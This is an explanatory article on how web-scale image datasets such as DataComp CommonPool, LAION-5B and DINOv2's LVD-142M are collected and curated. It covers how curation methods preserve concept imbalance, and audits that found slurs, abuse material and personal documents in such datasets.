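# Privacy and bias in automatically assembled web-scale image datasets, and face blurring as a remedy

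## How web-scale image datasets are assembled automatically

A web-scale image dataset is a collection of millions or billions of pictures that software gathers from public web pages, usually with some text from the page. Developers use these collections to train models that recognise objects, search photo libraries by description or generate pictures from a written prompt. For years the standard training set was labelled by hand. ImageNet, the best known, has a core of 1.2 million images that online workers sorted into 1,000 categories. OpenAI then trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on about two billion. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) puts the increase in size at a factor of 1,000. Nobody looks through them all, because viewing two billion pictures for one second each would take one person 63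 years without sleep.

Web-scale image datasets are assembled in two stages. Builders first gather an image pool, a huge collection of web images or links to them. They then curate the pool into a training set by filtering, removing duplicates, selecting and balancing. Software carries out both stages. A passport scan enters the pool the same way as a picture of a teapot, when a program follows the link to it from a web page that displays it.

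### How software compares pictures and text

Sorting billions of images requires some measure of whether two of them resemble each other. Comparing pixels works badly, because the same dog photographed from a metre to the left gives quite different pixels. Builders therefore run each image through a neural network that turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b* they usually compute the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists if one draws them as arrows:

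cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, if two dog photos have the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A bus photo at (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0 with the first dog photo. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same.

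CLIP extends this to language by pairing an image network with a text network, whose embeddings can be compared directly. Suppose a training batch contains pictures of a bicycle, a bowl of soup and a lighthouse, each with its caption. Training computes the bicycle picture's similarity to all three captions, then adjusts both networks to raise its similarity to its own caption relative to the other two. It then does the same for each caption, comparing it with the three pictures. Real batches are far larger. No annotator is involved, because the text found with the images on web pages serves as the labels.

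The CLIP score is the similarity that a trained CLIP model assigns to an image and its caption. A bicycle photo should score high with the caption "red city bike" and low with "IMG_2041" or "free shipping". Dataset builders often discard pairs with low scores.

A trained CLIP model can also sort images into categories for which it never had labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a bicycle" or "a photo of a tram", and the model picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. The user can choose any phrases, including ones that describe kinds of people, so the same procedure can be used to label people.

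Self-supervised learning uses no captions and instead trains the network on a task whose answer is in the picture itself. Meta's *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) gives two linked networks different crops of one photo, such as a dog's head and the whole dog on a beach. The first network learns to match the second's output. Some patches of the image are hidden from the first network, and it must also predict the second's output for those patches.

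### CommonPool, step by step

DataComp CommonPool has the fullest public record of how a large image pool was assembled. Gadre and colleagues released it in 2023 for a contest in which entrants use the same training code and computing budget, and compete only on their choice of training data. In one track they select part of the pool, and in the other they may also add data from elsewhere. The builders filtered the pool so lightly partly because they wanted to leave the selection to entrants.

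DataComp started from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has archived large parts of the web since 2007 and gives the archives away. It extracted every image link that came with alt-text, the description a page offers to people who cannot see the picture, from snapshots between 2014 and November 2022, and used the alt-text as the caption. Deleting exact repeats left about 88 billion pairs of link and caption. No images had been downloaded yet, so this step compared only text, and a photo stored at two addresses stayed in twice.

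Between December 2022 and March 2023, the builders tried to download around 40 billion of these images but obtained only about 16.8 billion, partly because of dead links and throttled connections. The program shrank large pictures to at most 512 pixels on the longer side. For every image-caption pair, it then computed embeddings and CLIP scores from two versions of CLIP, scores for explicit content in the image and in the caption, and a score for similarity to known test images. It also recorded a bounding box around each face that a face detector found.

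Gadre and colleagues then applied two filters for explicit material. For text, they used Detoxify, a language model that rates text for obscenity, threats, insults and the like, and dropped any pair whose caption scored above 0.1 in any category. It struggled with innuendo, acronyms and captions in several languages. For images, they trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings of 682,000 example pictures, and it sorted 97.4% of a held-out test set correctly. It flagged 14.4% of a random 40,000 images from the pool, where Google's commercial filter flagged 3.5%, so it errs towards discarding images. Together the filters removed about 19% of the pairs and left 13.6 billion. Gadre and colleagues still thought it "highly likely" that toxic content remained, which is hard to dispute, since the pool would hold more than a million toxic images even if only one in 10,000 slipped through.

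In the last filtering step, the builders removed downloaded images that were near-copies of images in the contest's test sets, because a model trained on the test images would score misleadingly well. This removed about 3% of the downloads and left 13.1 billion pairs, from which the builders drew 12.8 billion at random.

None of these filters removed images for showing faces or people. The metadata includes the face detector's output, and the blurring happens later, when someone downloads the images.

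Gadre and colleagues published a table that contains no images. Each row holds an image link, a caption, the original width and height, the CLIP embeddings and scores, the face boxes, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the image file that changes if the file changes. The table is on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, under a licence that permits commercial use. The builders say they withheld the raw images for safety and offer no archive copy because of its size.

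Anyone who wants the images in CommonPool must run a script that scrapes them again from up to 12.8 billion listed addresses. Copies differ slightly because pages vanish and files change, though users can detect replaced images by checking the hashes. A photo removed from a website will be missing from later downloads but will remain in earlier copies. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, an audit of the dataset, that the script blurs faces by default but users can turn this off. They also report, citing one of the download tool's developers, that the tool does not check a site's current robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what to leave alone, although it does respect tags that do the same for individual images. Many sites tightened their robots.txt files from 2023 on, after Common Crawl had collected the links.

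Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including the smaller versions, by the time of their audit. Half a million of those downloads were in October 2024.

Builders curate heavily because training on an entire pool, such as CommonPool, is a poor use of computing time. Gadre and colleagues' best training set, DataComp-1B, contains the 1.4 billion pairs that had a CLIP score in the top 30% and also looked like something in ImageNet. A model trained on it classified 79.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without labelled examples, against 72.3% for a model trained with the same computation on the unfiltered pool.

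### The image-only route

Oquab and colleagues needed no captions for DINOv2, so they built their pool from pictures alone. They too took image links from a public archive of crawled web pages. They discarded unsafe or restricted addresses, downloaded the rest, filtered explicit content and blurred identifiable faces. This gave them 1.2 billion unique images. (Their appendix, which describes the clean-up in more detail, begins at 1.3 billion.)

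The team then removed duplicates by comparing the images themselves; CommonPool was not deduplicated this way. For each image, the software found the 64 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, linked those with a similarity above 0.6, and kept one image from each linked group. About 1.1 billion images remained. A second pass removed roughly a third of these because they were too similar to images in the datasets chosen for evaluating the model, leaving 744 million.

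Oquab and colleagues then chose seed sets, which are smaller trusted datasets such as ImageNet and a collection of landmark photos, and retrieved the pool images most similar to them. The making of CommonPool had no such step. The resulting dataset, LVD-142M, holds 142 million images, of which about 17 million came directly from the seed sets and the other 125 million from retrieval. The clean-up and retrieval took less than two days on 160 graphics processors.

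Captions create a privacy risk in CLIP-style datasets because they can include a person's name alongside their picture. An image-only dataset can include a name only if it is legible in the picture itself, such as on a badge or a letter.

### Two datasets that their makers withdrew

Researchers were collecting images automatically before CLIP. In 2008, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, of MIT and New York University, published 80 Million Tiny Images. They searched for about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, on image search engines and saved the results as 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails. Because WordNet includes slurs, some of the dataset's categories were slurs. VentureBeat reported nearly 2,000 images under the N-word, and others under labels such as "child molester".

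The problem with the labels became public only after twelve years, when Prabhu and Birhane (2020) published examples in *Large Datasets*. They also listed the large image collections of the day, including ImageNet and Tiny Images, and counted how many pictures in each had the consent of the people shown. The count was zero for every collection. They also criticized treating a Creative Commons licence as permission, because it settles the copyright even though the person in the photo may not have agreed to anything.

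In the summer of 2020, the creators of Tiny Images took the dataset offline permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies. According to The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they said the images were too numerous and too small for even manual checking to guarantee a clean dataset.

OpenAI released CLIP but kept its 400 million training pairs private, and in 2021 the German nonprofit LAION set out to build an open equivalent. It released LAION-400M first, then LAION-5B in March 2022, with 5.85 billion links and captions from Common Crawl. LAION admitted a pair to the English part only if its CLIP score exceeded 0.28, so the contents of the open dataset depended partly on a model that OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data. CommonPool's builders later adapted LAION's method but did not use the CLIP score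 as an entry condition. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's rule to CommonPool, it kept 1.3 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs.

LAION also filtered for illegal material, but some got through. The Stanford report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) found links in LAION-5B to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. By then, developers had trained the popular image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney on parts of the dataset.

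LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and reissued it in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) describes the changes. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed in 2023 to stop anyone from slipping altered pictures into the dataset, so it could find matches without opening any links. It deleted 2,236 links. It also removed links that matched a list of 399 from Human Rights Watch, which had reported possible private information about children. The new release has about 5.5 billion pairs and comes in two versions, the stricter of which also removes most pornography.

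LAION treats 2,236 links as an upper bound on the abuse material, and many of those links were probably dead. The bound covers only images that the partner organisations had recorded by July 2024, because an unreported image has no hash to match.

### Pools in use in 2025 and 2026

Meta built a newer pool, larger than CommonPool, from its social network Instagram instead of Common Crawl. For its successor to DINOv2, it collected about 17 billion images from public posts and relied on Instagram's moderation to screen out harmful ones. According to *DINOv3* (2025), curation cut these to 1.689 billion, which Meta combined with images it retrieved using seed sets.

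*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) starts from two billion web images and criticizes Meta's selection method, which uses test-related datasets as seeds. The paper argues that this gives good scores now but risks a model that performs badly on anything unlike the tests. Its own method relies on the images' properties instead, and mainly reduces the number of product photos and pages of text, which dominate the raw web.

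Others have copied Meta's approach in simpler form. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes how the developers of the LingBot-Vision model cut an in-house pool of two billion images to 161 million, choosing about five sixths of those by retrieval. The model matched or beat Meta's on tasks such as judging depth. Its developers credit their training method more than their data. They may be right, but the two models differ in both, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

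DataComp-1B, LVD-142M, LVD-1689M and the LingBot-Vision set are each 8% to 12% of the size of the pool they were selected from. The rules that discard the rest therefore strongly affect which images a model is trained on.

For most commercial models those rules are unknown, though Meta at least names its source and gives totals. In 2024 LAION listed OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models whose makers do not disclose how they put their data together, along with models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Mistral. Hong and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025. Google researchers had earlier published well-known results from JFT-300M, a collection of more than 300 million images, but in 2020 Prabhu and Birhane could not even find out what "JFT" stood for.

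Secrecy also distorts what is known about the problem. Outsiders found the slurs in Tiny Images and the abuse material in LAION-5B because the builders had published those datasets, and a private dataset may have a clean reputation only because no outsider has examined it. It is also unclear where the open datasets end up. CommonPool's builders meant it for research and warned against using it in products, but Hong and colleagues found people on the project's GitHub page who mentioned downloading it for a company, though they could not establish what the downloads were for.

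## How automatic selection favours concepts that are already common

In this field, a concept is whatever a group of similar images has in common, such as dogs, ploughs, birthday cakes or screenshots of web pages. A few concepts fill a large part of any pool of web images, while most appear rarely. Researchers call this distribution long-tailed because, when concepts are sorted from most to least frequent, the counts fall steeply and then continue in a long, low tail. Dataset builders discard around nine tenths of a pool during curation, so they could even out the distribution, but some standard methods preserve much of the imbalance or replace it with that of another dataset.

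### What rarity costs a model

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five training datasets, which range from 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They took the concepts from 27 datasets used to test models. For each concept, they searched the captions for the word, ran an image-tagging model over the images, and counted an image-caption pair only if both methods found the concept. They needed both checks because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image shared none of the concepts.

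More than two thirds of the concepts hardly occurred. The four datasets that Udandarao and colleagues compared came from different websites and used different cleaning rules, but this made little difference to how often each concept appeared. The concept counts of any two datasets had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.97.

The team then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators that other developers had trained on these datasets. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed the logarithm of its frequency:

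accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain needs ten times as many new pictures as the one before. The basic case for balancing a dataset is that a rare class gains more from extra pictures than a common class loses by giving them up. Suppose the gain is five points per tenfold increase, and a training set has 10,000 dog pictures and 100 plough pictures. Replacing 900 of the dog pictures with plough pictures loses about 0.2 points on dogs and gains five on ploughs.

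The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they tested models trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions. It is still a correlation, and rare things may also be harder to recognise. Small brown snakes, for example, are difficult to tell apart however many photos are available.

Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) avoided this objection in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* by keeping the categories the same and changing only how many pictures each one had. They resampled ImageNet so that the category sizes followed a power law, in which a higher exponent makes the sizes fall more steeply. A model trained on the original, fairly even dataset classified 82.7% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.0% with an exponent of 0.5, 74.2% with 1 and 57.0% with 2. ImageNet has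 only about 1,280 photos per category, so a heavily skewed version must repeat photos or contain fewer of them. Some of the drop probably comes from that loss of variety.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts they had found, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 pictures and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for more capable models, so newer ones may well have narrowed it further. Image generators had trouble too. Versions of Stable Diffusion from that period could not draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

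### How DINOv2 retrieves images from seed sets

Oquab and colleagues tried to avoid the web's imbalance in LVD-142M, the DINOv2 training set, by searching a pool of web images for ones that resembled those in trusted datasets. They first used a network trained on ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million photos, to compute an embedding for every image in the trusted datasets and the pool.

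The selection method depended on the size of the seed set. If it had more than a million images, the software retrieved the pool images with the highest cosine similarity to each seed image. It retrieved four for each image in ImageNet-22k and in a collection of landmark photos, and 32 for each image in ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-category core of ImageNet. For smaller seed sets, the software first used the k-means algorithm to group the pool into 100,000 clusters of similar images. It then took 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three seed images, up to one million per seed set.

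Oquab and colleagues chose four neighbours per seed because larger numbers caused more collisions, in which several seeds retrieve the same image. The matches still looked good at those larger numbers.

Retrieval keeps the proportions of the seed set. If the seeds include 90 dog photos and 10 plough photos, fetching four neighbours for each gives up to 360 dogs and 40 ploughs, which is still nine to one, even if the pool contains a hundred thousand ploughs. If the pool contains only 15, retrieval returns those 15 and then the images that look most like ploughs, perhaps harrows and old carts, so the actual ratio of dogs to ploughs is even higher.

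Real seed sets can be more lopsided than that. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k are dog breeds, while a single category covers ploughs.

In the published composition of LVD-142M, about 112 million of the 142 million entries (79%) are ImageNet-22k photos or images retrieved for ImageNet-22k and ImageNet-1k. Each ImageNet-1k photo accounts for 37 entries, compared with five for a photo that is only in ImageNet-22k. Because ImageNet-22k includes ImageNet-1k, both kinds of photo count as one entry themselves and bring in four neighbours through ImageNet-22k, but an ImageNet-1k photo brings in another 32 through ImageNet-1k.

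Among the smaller seed sets, the limit of one million images gave individual photos very unequal weight. A set of 1,020 flower photos brought in a million images, and so did 397,121 photos of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Each flower photo therefore counted for about 390 times as much as each museum photo. The limit keeps the datasets in balance with one another, as Oquab and colleagues intended, but the resulting proportions are a poor representation of the world.

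The same figures suggest that LVD-142M contains repeated images. The number of images retrieved for ImageNet-22k is exactly four times the number of seeds, and the number for ImageNet-1k is exactly 32 times. Either no two seeds shared a neighbour, which is hard to believe, or the dataset includes shared neighbours more than once. In the second case, images that resemble many seeds get extra weight.

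The embedding network separately affects which images are selected, because it determines which ones count as similar. If it placed photos of wooden ploughs pulled by oxen among farm carts, far from the tractor-drawn ploughs in the seed set, retrieval would miss the ox-drawn ploughs, however many the pool contained, and no later step would reveal the gap. Oquab and colleagues write that they filter images with "no pretrained encoders", but the retrieval network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k. That training used no labels, but people had chosen the photos.

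These blind spots can pass from one generation of models to the next. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* reports that the developers of LingBot-Vision used a DINOv2 model to compute the embeddings for their retrieval. Their 2026 training set therefore depends on a network trained on LVD-142M, which Oquab and colleagues had assembled with a network trained on ImageNet-22k. The LingBot-Vision developers also included no step for rebalancing concepts.

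### Why equal samples from clusters do not give equal concepts

A builder without seed sets could group the pool into clusters and take the same number of images from each. The usual tool is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm looks for *k* centre points, called centroids, that make the following total as small as possible:

total distortion = sum over all images of ‖*x* − *c*(*x*)‖²

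In this formula *x* is an image's embedding and *c*(*x*) is the nearest centroid. Each image belongs to the cluster of its nearest centroid.

Equal sampling would work if each concept formed one cluster, but minimising total distortion can split a common concept into several clusters and merge rare ones. Vo and colleagues give an example with points on a line: 5,000 spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two at 2, and two at 3. A person asked for three clusters would put one at each place, which gives a distortion of 16.7. The algorithm gets a lower total by splitting the 5,000 points around 1 into two clusters and merging the other four into one centred at 2.5. The paper gives the new total as 6.0, though it works out to about 5.2.

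The same happened with real images. Vo and colleagues divided 743 million web pictures into 10,000 clusters and matched each cluster to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The "website" category matched 300 clusters, compared with an average of ten per category. A dataset builder who took 10,000 images from every cluster would get three million screenshots of web pages.

A mathematical result that Vo and colleagues take from Paul Zador's work on data compression describes how strong the effect is. Let *p* be the density of images at some point in the embedding space, meaning how tightly they crowd together there, and let *d* be the number of dimensions. When there are very many clusters,

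density of centroids ∝ *p*^(*d*/(*d*+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so the centroids are spread more evenly than the images. *Distributional Clustering* (2019) gives a more general form of this law, but treats the flattening as a distortion to correct, because its aim is to find a few points that represent the original data faithfully. For balancing, however, the flattening is too weak.

In two dimensions, the exponent is 2/4, or one half. If the dog and plough regions have equal area but the dog region is nine times as dense, it gets √9 = 3 times as many centroids. Taking equal numbers of images from each cluster therefore reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to 3:1. Running k-means again on the centroids reduces the ratio to √3:1, or about 1.7:1.

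As the number of dimensions grows, the exponent approaches 1 and k-means hardly flattens the distribution. The table shows how much of a 9:1 imbalance remains according to the formula.

| Dimensions | Exponent | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 : 1 | 1.7 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 6.2 : 1 | 4.6 : 1 | 2.9 : 1 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 8.96 : 1 | 8.92 : 1 | 8.85 : 1 |

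The last row matters because the embeddings Vo and colleagues used have 1,024 numbers. At that rate, it would take about 355 rounds just to get from 9:1 to 3:1. Real images probably behave as if they had far fewer dimensions, because they do not vary freely in all 1,024. Similarly, places on the Earth's surface lie in three-dimensional space, but latitude and longitude are enough to tell them apart.

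### Hierarchical k-means

Vo and colleagues used repeated clustering to curate 743 million images. They first grouped the images into 10 million clusters, then clustered the centroids into 500,000 groups, those groups' centroids into 50,000, and those into 10,000. From the second level on, each centroid counts once, however many images it represents. This removes much of the advantage that common concepts have in ordinary k-means.

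This can be repeated only a limited number of times, because each level has far fewer points than the one below. The team therefore added a resampling step. At each of the upper three levels, the software picked a limited number of points close to each centroid, ran k-means on this more even selection, and reassigned all the level's points to the new centroids. It did this ten times per level, for more than 30 rounds of k-means in all. Vo and colleagues prove that flattening a distribution as the formula describes always brings it closer to uniform, unless it is uniform already.

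The software then draws the training set by dividing the target number of images as evenly as possible among the 10,000 top-level clusters, then dividing each cluster's share among the smaller clusters within it, and so on down the hierarchy. If a cluster has fewer images than its share, the software takes all of them. For example, if three clusters contain 1,000, 300 and 20 images and the target is 520, it takes 250, 250 and 20. When the team balanced only the top level and not the lower ones, the resulting model did worse on every test they report for that comparison.

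More levels of k-means generally helped. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because earlier models got them wrong, a model trained on the raw pool scored 46.9%. Balancing the pool with ordinary k-means raised this to 58.0%, two levels gave 65.4%, and four levels gave 66.4%. Ordinary k-means helped more than one would expect from the last row of the table, which also suggests that the images have fewer effective dimensions.

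Vo and colleagues also built a dataset of 100 million images by retrieving the nearest neighbours of ImageNet-1k photos from the same pool. Their comparison of larger models trained with each method is the most direct test of seed retrieval against balancing.

| Test | Raw pool | Retrieved with ImageNet-1k seeds | Hierarchical k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos (% correct) | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
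| ObjectNet, household objects at unusual angles (% correct) | 67.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 |
| iNaturalist 2018, plant and animal species (% correct) | 72.2 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Finding Paris landmarks (score out of 100) | 75.6 | 65.7 | 79.5 |
| Finding Oxford landmarks (score out of 100) | 35.8 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Judging depth indoors (error, lower is better) | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.335 |

Retrieval did best on ImageNet, as expected, but did worse than the uncurated pool on ObjectNet and both landmark sets. DINOv2 used many more seed sets, including landmarks, so its weaknesses will be different. The comparison still shows that retrieval can make a model worse than no curation would on subjects the seeds do not cover.

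Balancing also reduces some concepts' share of the data. Among the 50 largest clusters in the pool, nine showed bedrooms, other interiors or buildings. Together they contained more than 35 million images, 5% of the pool. Only about 600,000 of these are in the balanced dataset, where they form 0.6%. Vo and colleagues think this is why the model trained on the raw pool was slightly better at judging depth in rooms. The right share for interiors depends on what the model is for, so it can't be determined by clustering alone.

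A greater weakness is that the method balances regions of an embedding space, so its results depend on the network that produces the embeddings. Vo and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet-1k. When they replaced it with a network trained on their raw pool, the resulting model scored 39.6% on ImageNet-A, well below the 46.9% they got with no curation. It also did worse than with no curation on five of the other six tests. A network trained on ImageNet-22k generally gave better results than the ImageNet-1k one. So the method needs no seed images or labels, but it works well only if someone has already trained a good network on a hand-picked dataset. It may also favour the subjects that dataset covers in detail. A network that has learned to separate a hundred breeds of dog probably spreads dogs over a large region, and sampling evenly across the space would then give dogs a large share of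 the selected images.

*SigLino* (2025) adapts the method to build OpenLVD200M, a balanced set of 200 million images from a pool of 2.3 billion. Part of the pool came from LAION, and balancing could not restore the images that LAION's CLIP-score filter had already removed. To save computing time, *SigLino* clusters the DINOv3 embeddings of a random billion images and then assigns the rest to those clusters. This ran on 12 computers with several graphics processors each, and the paper estimates that the original procedure would need 45.

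### Limiting each concept by its captions

Captions offer a simpler way to balance a dataset, because words can stand in for concepts. OpenAI briefly described how it collected CLIP's training data. It searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) reconstructed this procedure and released the code as MetaCLIP.

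Their list of 500,000 entries combines all the sets of synonyms in WordNet, words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, and the titles of much-viewed Wikipedia articles. They searched captions from Common Crawl for these entries and found 5.6 billion matches in 1.6 billion image-caption pairs. About 95% of the matches came from the 16,000 entries (3.2% of the list) that had more than 20,000 matches each, while 114,000 entries had none.

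The software then gives each entry a probability. The probability is 1 for an entry with 20,000 matches or fewer, and 20,000 divided by the number of matches for a more common one. "Photo" has 54 million matches, so its probability is about 1 in 2,700. The software makes a random draw for every entry in a caption and keeps the pair if at least one draw succeeds. It will always keep a pair captioned "photo of a tropical kingbird" if the bird's name is an entry with 20,000 matches or fewer. It will usually discard one captioned "untitled photo".

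Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 texts containing "photo" remain after this step. That can't be right under their own rule, since every caption with both "photo" and a rare entry is kept. The rule limits how many pairs are selected because of a common word, but many more pairs can contain that word.

The method still works well. Xu and colleagues trained identical models on different sets of 400 million pairs and tested them on ImageNet without labelled examples. Random English pairs gave 57.4% accuracy. Keeping only pairs that matched an entry raised this to 60.8%, and balancing raised it to 65.5%, above the 63.4% for OpenAI's own data. Balancing improved accuracy more than matching and needed no embedding network.

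Using a list of words also has problems. The limit removes images from common entries but adds none to rare ones, and the 114,000 entries without a match still have no pictures. Things that have a name in Yoruba or Quechua but none in the English Wikipedia have no entry. The list also includes all of WordNet, the database whose slurs became image categories in 80 Million Tiny Images. Captions often don't mention what is in a picture, so a limit on the word "dog" doesn't affect photos of dogs captioned "Sunday at the beach".

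### DINOv3's mixture and the dispute about benchmarks

Meta used both clustering and retrieval to build the training data for DINOv3. It used hierarchical k-means to cut its Instagram pool down to LVD-1689M, which *DINOv3* calls a "background" dataset. It also added images retrieved with seed sets and a small amount of specialised data, notably ImageNet-1k. The mixture combines broad coverage with extra examples of what standard tests measure.

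*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* criticises the choice of seeds in DINOv2 and DINOv3. Its authors, most of whom are at Meta and two of whom also worked on DINOv2, call the curation of both "benchmark-centric". They also object to the direct use of benchmark training images, which they say can appear up to 100 times as often as others.

The published list of seed sets for DINOv2 supports the objection about seeds. It includes the training portions of Food-101, Stanford Cars and many other datasets on which Oquab and colleagues then tested the model. They disclosed this and said they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks. They also removed near-copies of the test images and kept some datasets, including iNaturalist, out of the seed sets to test the model on unfamiliar material. This is legitimate, but a high score on Food-101 is weaker evidence of how the model will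 handle a subject that nobody thought to include.

The critics' own model, Pixio, learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and they use the same task to select data. They trained a model on two billion raw web images and measured how badly it reconstructed each one. For every image, they then drew a random number between 0 and 1 and kept the image if its error was at least that large, so an image with an error of 0.2 had a 20% chance of being kept. Shoes on a white background are easy to reconstruct, so most product photos of this kind were dropped. Pages of text are hard to reconstruct, so the team removed many of them with a separate filter for images with little variety of colour.

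This method avoids seed sets and word lists, but it selects for difficulty rather than rarity. A crowded market has a high error whether the pool contains ten such photos or ten million, and the method may discard a plain photo of a rare tool along with the shoes. It thins out two very common kinds of picture and leaves the rest of the imbalance largely unchanged.

The test results are inconclusive. With most of the network frozen, Pixio estimated depth in indoor scenes more accurately than DINOv3, with an error of 0.268 against 0.320. But the two models differ in training method as well as data, so this is weak evidence about curation. In another comparison, Pixio was less accurate than both DINO models on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. Pixio's developers attribute this to the more than one million street photos that went directly into DINOv2's training set. That explanation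 is reasonable, and it also shows that builders keep adding benchmark data because it works for the uses they have in mind.

### Celebrities in CommonPool

The same imbalance affects people as well as objects. Hong and colleagues measured it in CommonPool by searching for the names of celebrities. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest official version, a random 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They took the names from Pantheon 2020, a list of about 48,000 well-known people who were alive when it was compiled and had Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. They searched both the captions and any text that software could read in the images, leaving out names that also belong to designer brands or have another everyday meaning, such as that of the rapper 50 Cent.

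About 113,000 pairs mentioned someone on the list, which is just under 1% of the sample. At that rate, the full pool would contain around 113 million such pairs. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's, followed by the names of other American politicians, athletes, musicians and authors. Across the whole list, the most common occupations were actor, athlete, musician and politician, and most of the pairs mentioned people from the United States or the United Kingdom.

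The choice of list affects these results because the list includes only people who are famous in many languages, while the auditors concentrated on English text. But they found a similar pattern when they used software that picks out names without a list. A name in a caption does not prove that the person is in the picture, so the counts are best read as a measure of which people web captions mention.

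CommonPool was only lightly filtered, so this imbalance existed before anyone selected a training set. MetaCLIP's word list would reduce it for the most common names, because pictures that match a name are guaranteed places only if the name has no more than 20,000 matches. But the list includes the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, so many celebrities have their own entries, and their pictures are guaranteed places up to that limit. A person without such an article usually has no entry for their full name, so their photo gets in only if other words in the caption match an entry.

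## What personal information the datasets contain and how it gets out

Private individuals appear in web-scale image datasets alongside celebrities, sometimes with a home address or passport number. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues, who searched captions, images and metadata for anything that identified a person. Other researchers have looked for specific kinds of images in the LAION datasets. How far this information spreads depends on how easily people can search the datasets and how much of the data models can reproduce after training on it.

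### How the auditors searched CommonPool

Hong and colleagues used the same random sample in which they counted celebrity names, which contains 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the pool. They ran the official download script with its default settings, so they got what an ordinary user would get. About 21% of the image links failed, leaving roughly 10 million images.

Much of the personal information in an image is text, such as the number on a bank card, so the auditors needed software that reads text in pictures. They transcribed 100 random images by hand and tried four programs on them. The best, PaddleOCR, found 68% of the words, and the worst found 8%. Most of these programs are meant for documents, whereas text in web images is often on a screenshot or product label.

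The auditors then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal information, on the captions and the recognised text. It detects card numbers and email addresses by their format and uses a trained model to pick out names. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, and government ID numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 images. Many of these flags were wrong, because Presidio often mistakes a random string of digits for an account number. Hong and colleagues therefore used the flags and keyword searches only to find candidate images of documents, and counted an image only after looking at it themselves.

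This method produces few false alarms but misses a lot. The auditors would have missed a passport if its link had died, if the program had misread it, or if it contained none of their English search terms. All the dead links worked when Gadre and colleagues built the pool, so earlier copies probably contain more such documents.

### Identity documents and résumés

The auditors found bank cards with the full number and security code visible, US driving licences, Social Security numbers, birth certificates, and passports from several countries. They give no total, so the finding shows only that the pool contains such documents. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and US states often make these records public. Some of the other documents were fakes with captions about how to generate or buy card numbers.

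One image in CommonPool showed a military document with a Social Security number. Hong and colleagues traced it to a social media account under the same name as the person on the document. But CommonPool linked to a copy on a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed the image from the dataset.

To count résumés, the auditors searched the text in the images for terms such as "resume", "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter", and excluded images with template filler text. They checked the remaining 3,634 images by hand and found 805 that showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, they found someone online, usually on LinkedIn, with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as job title, city and graduation year.

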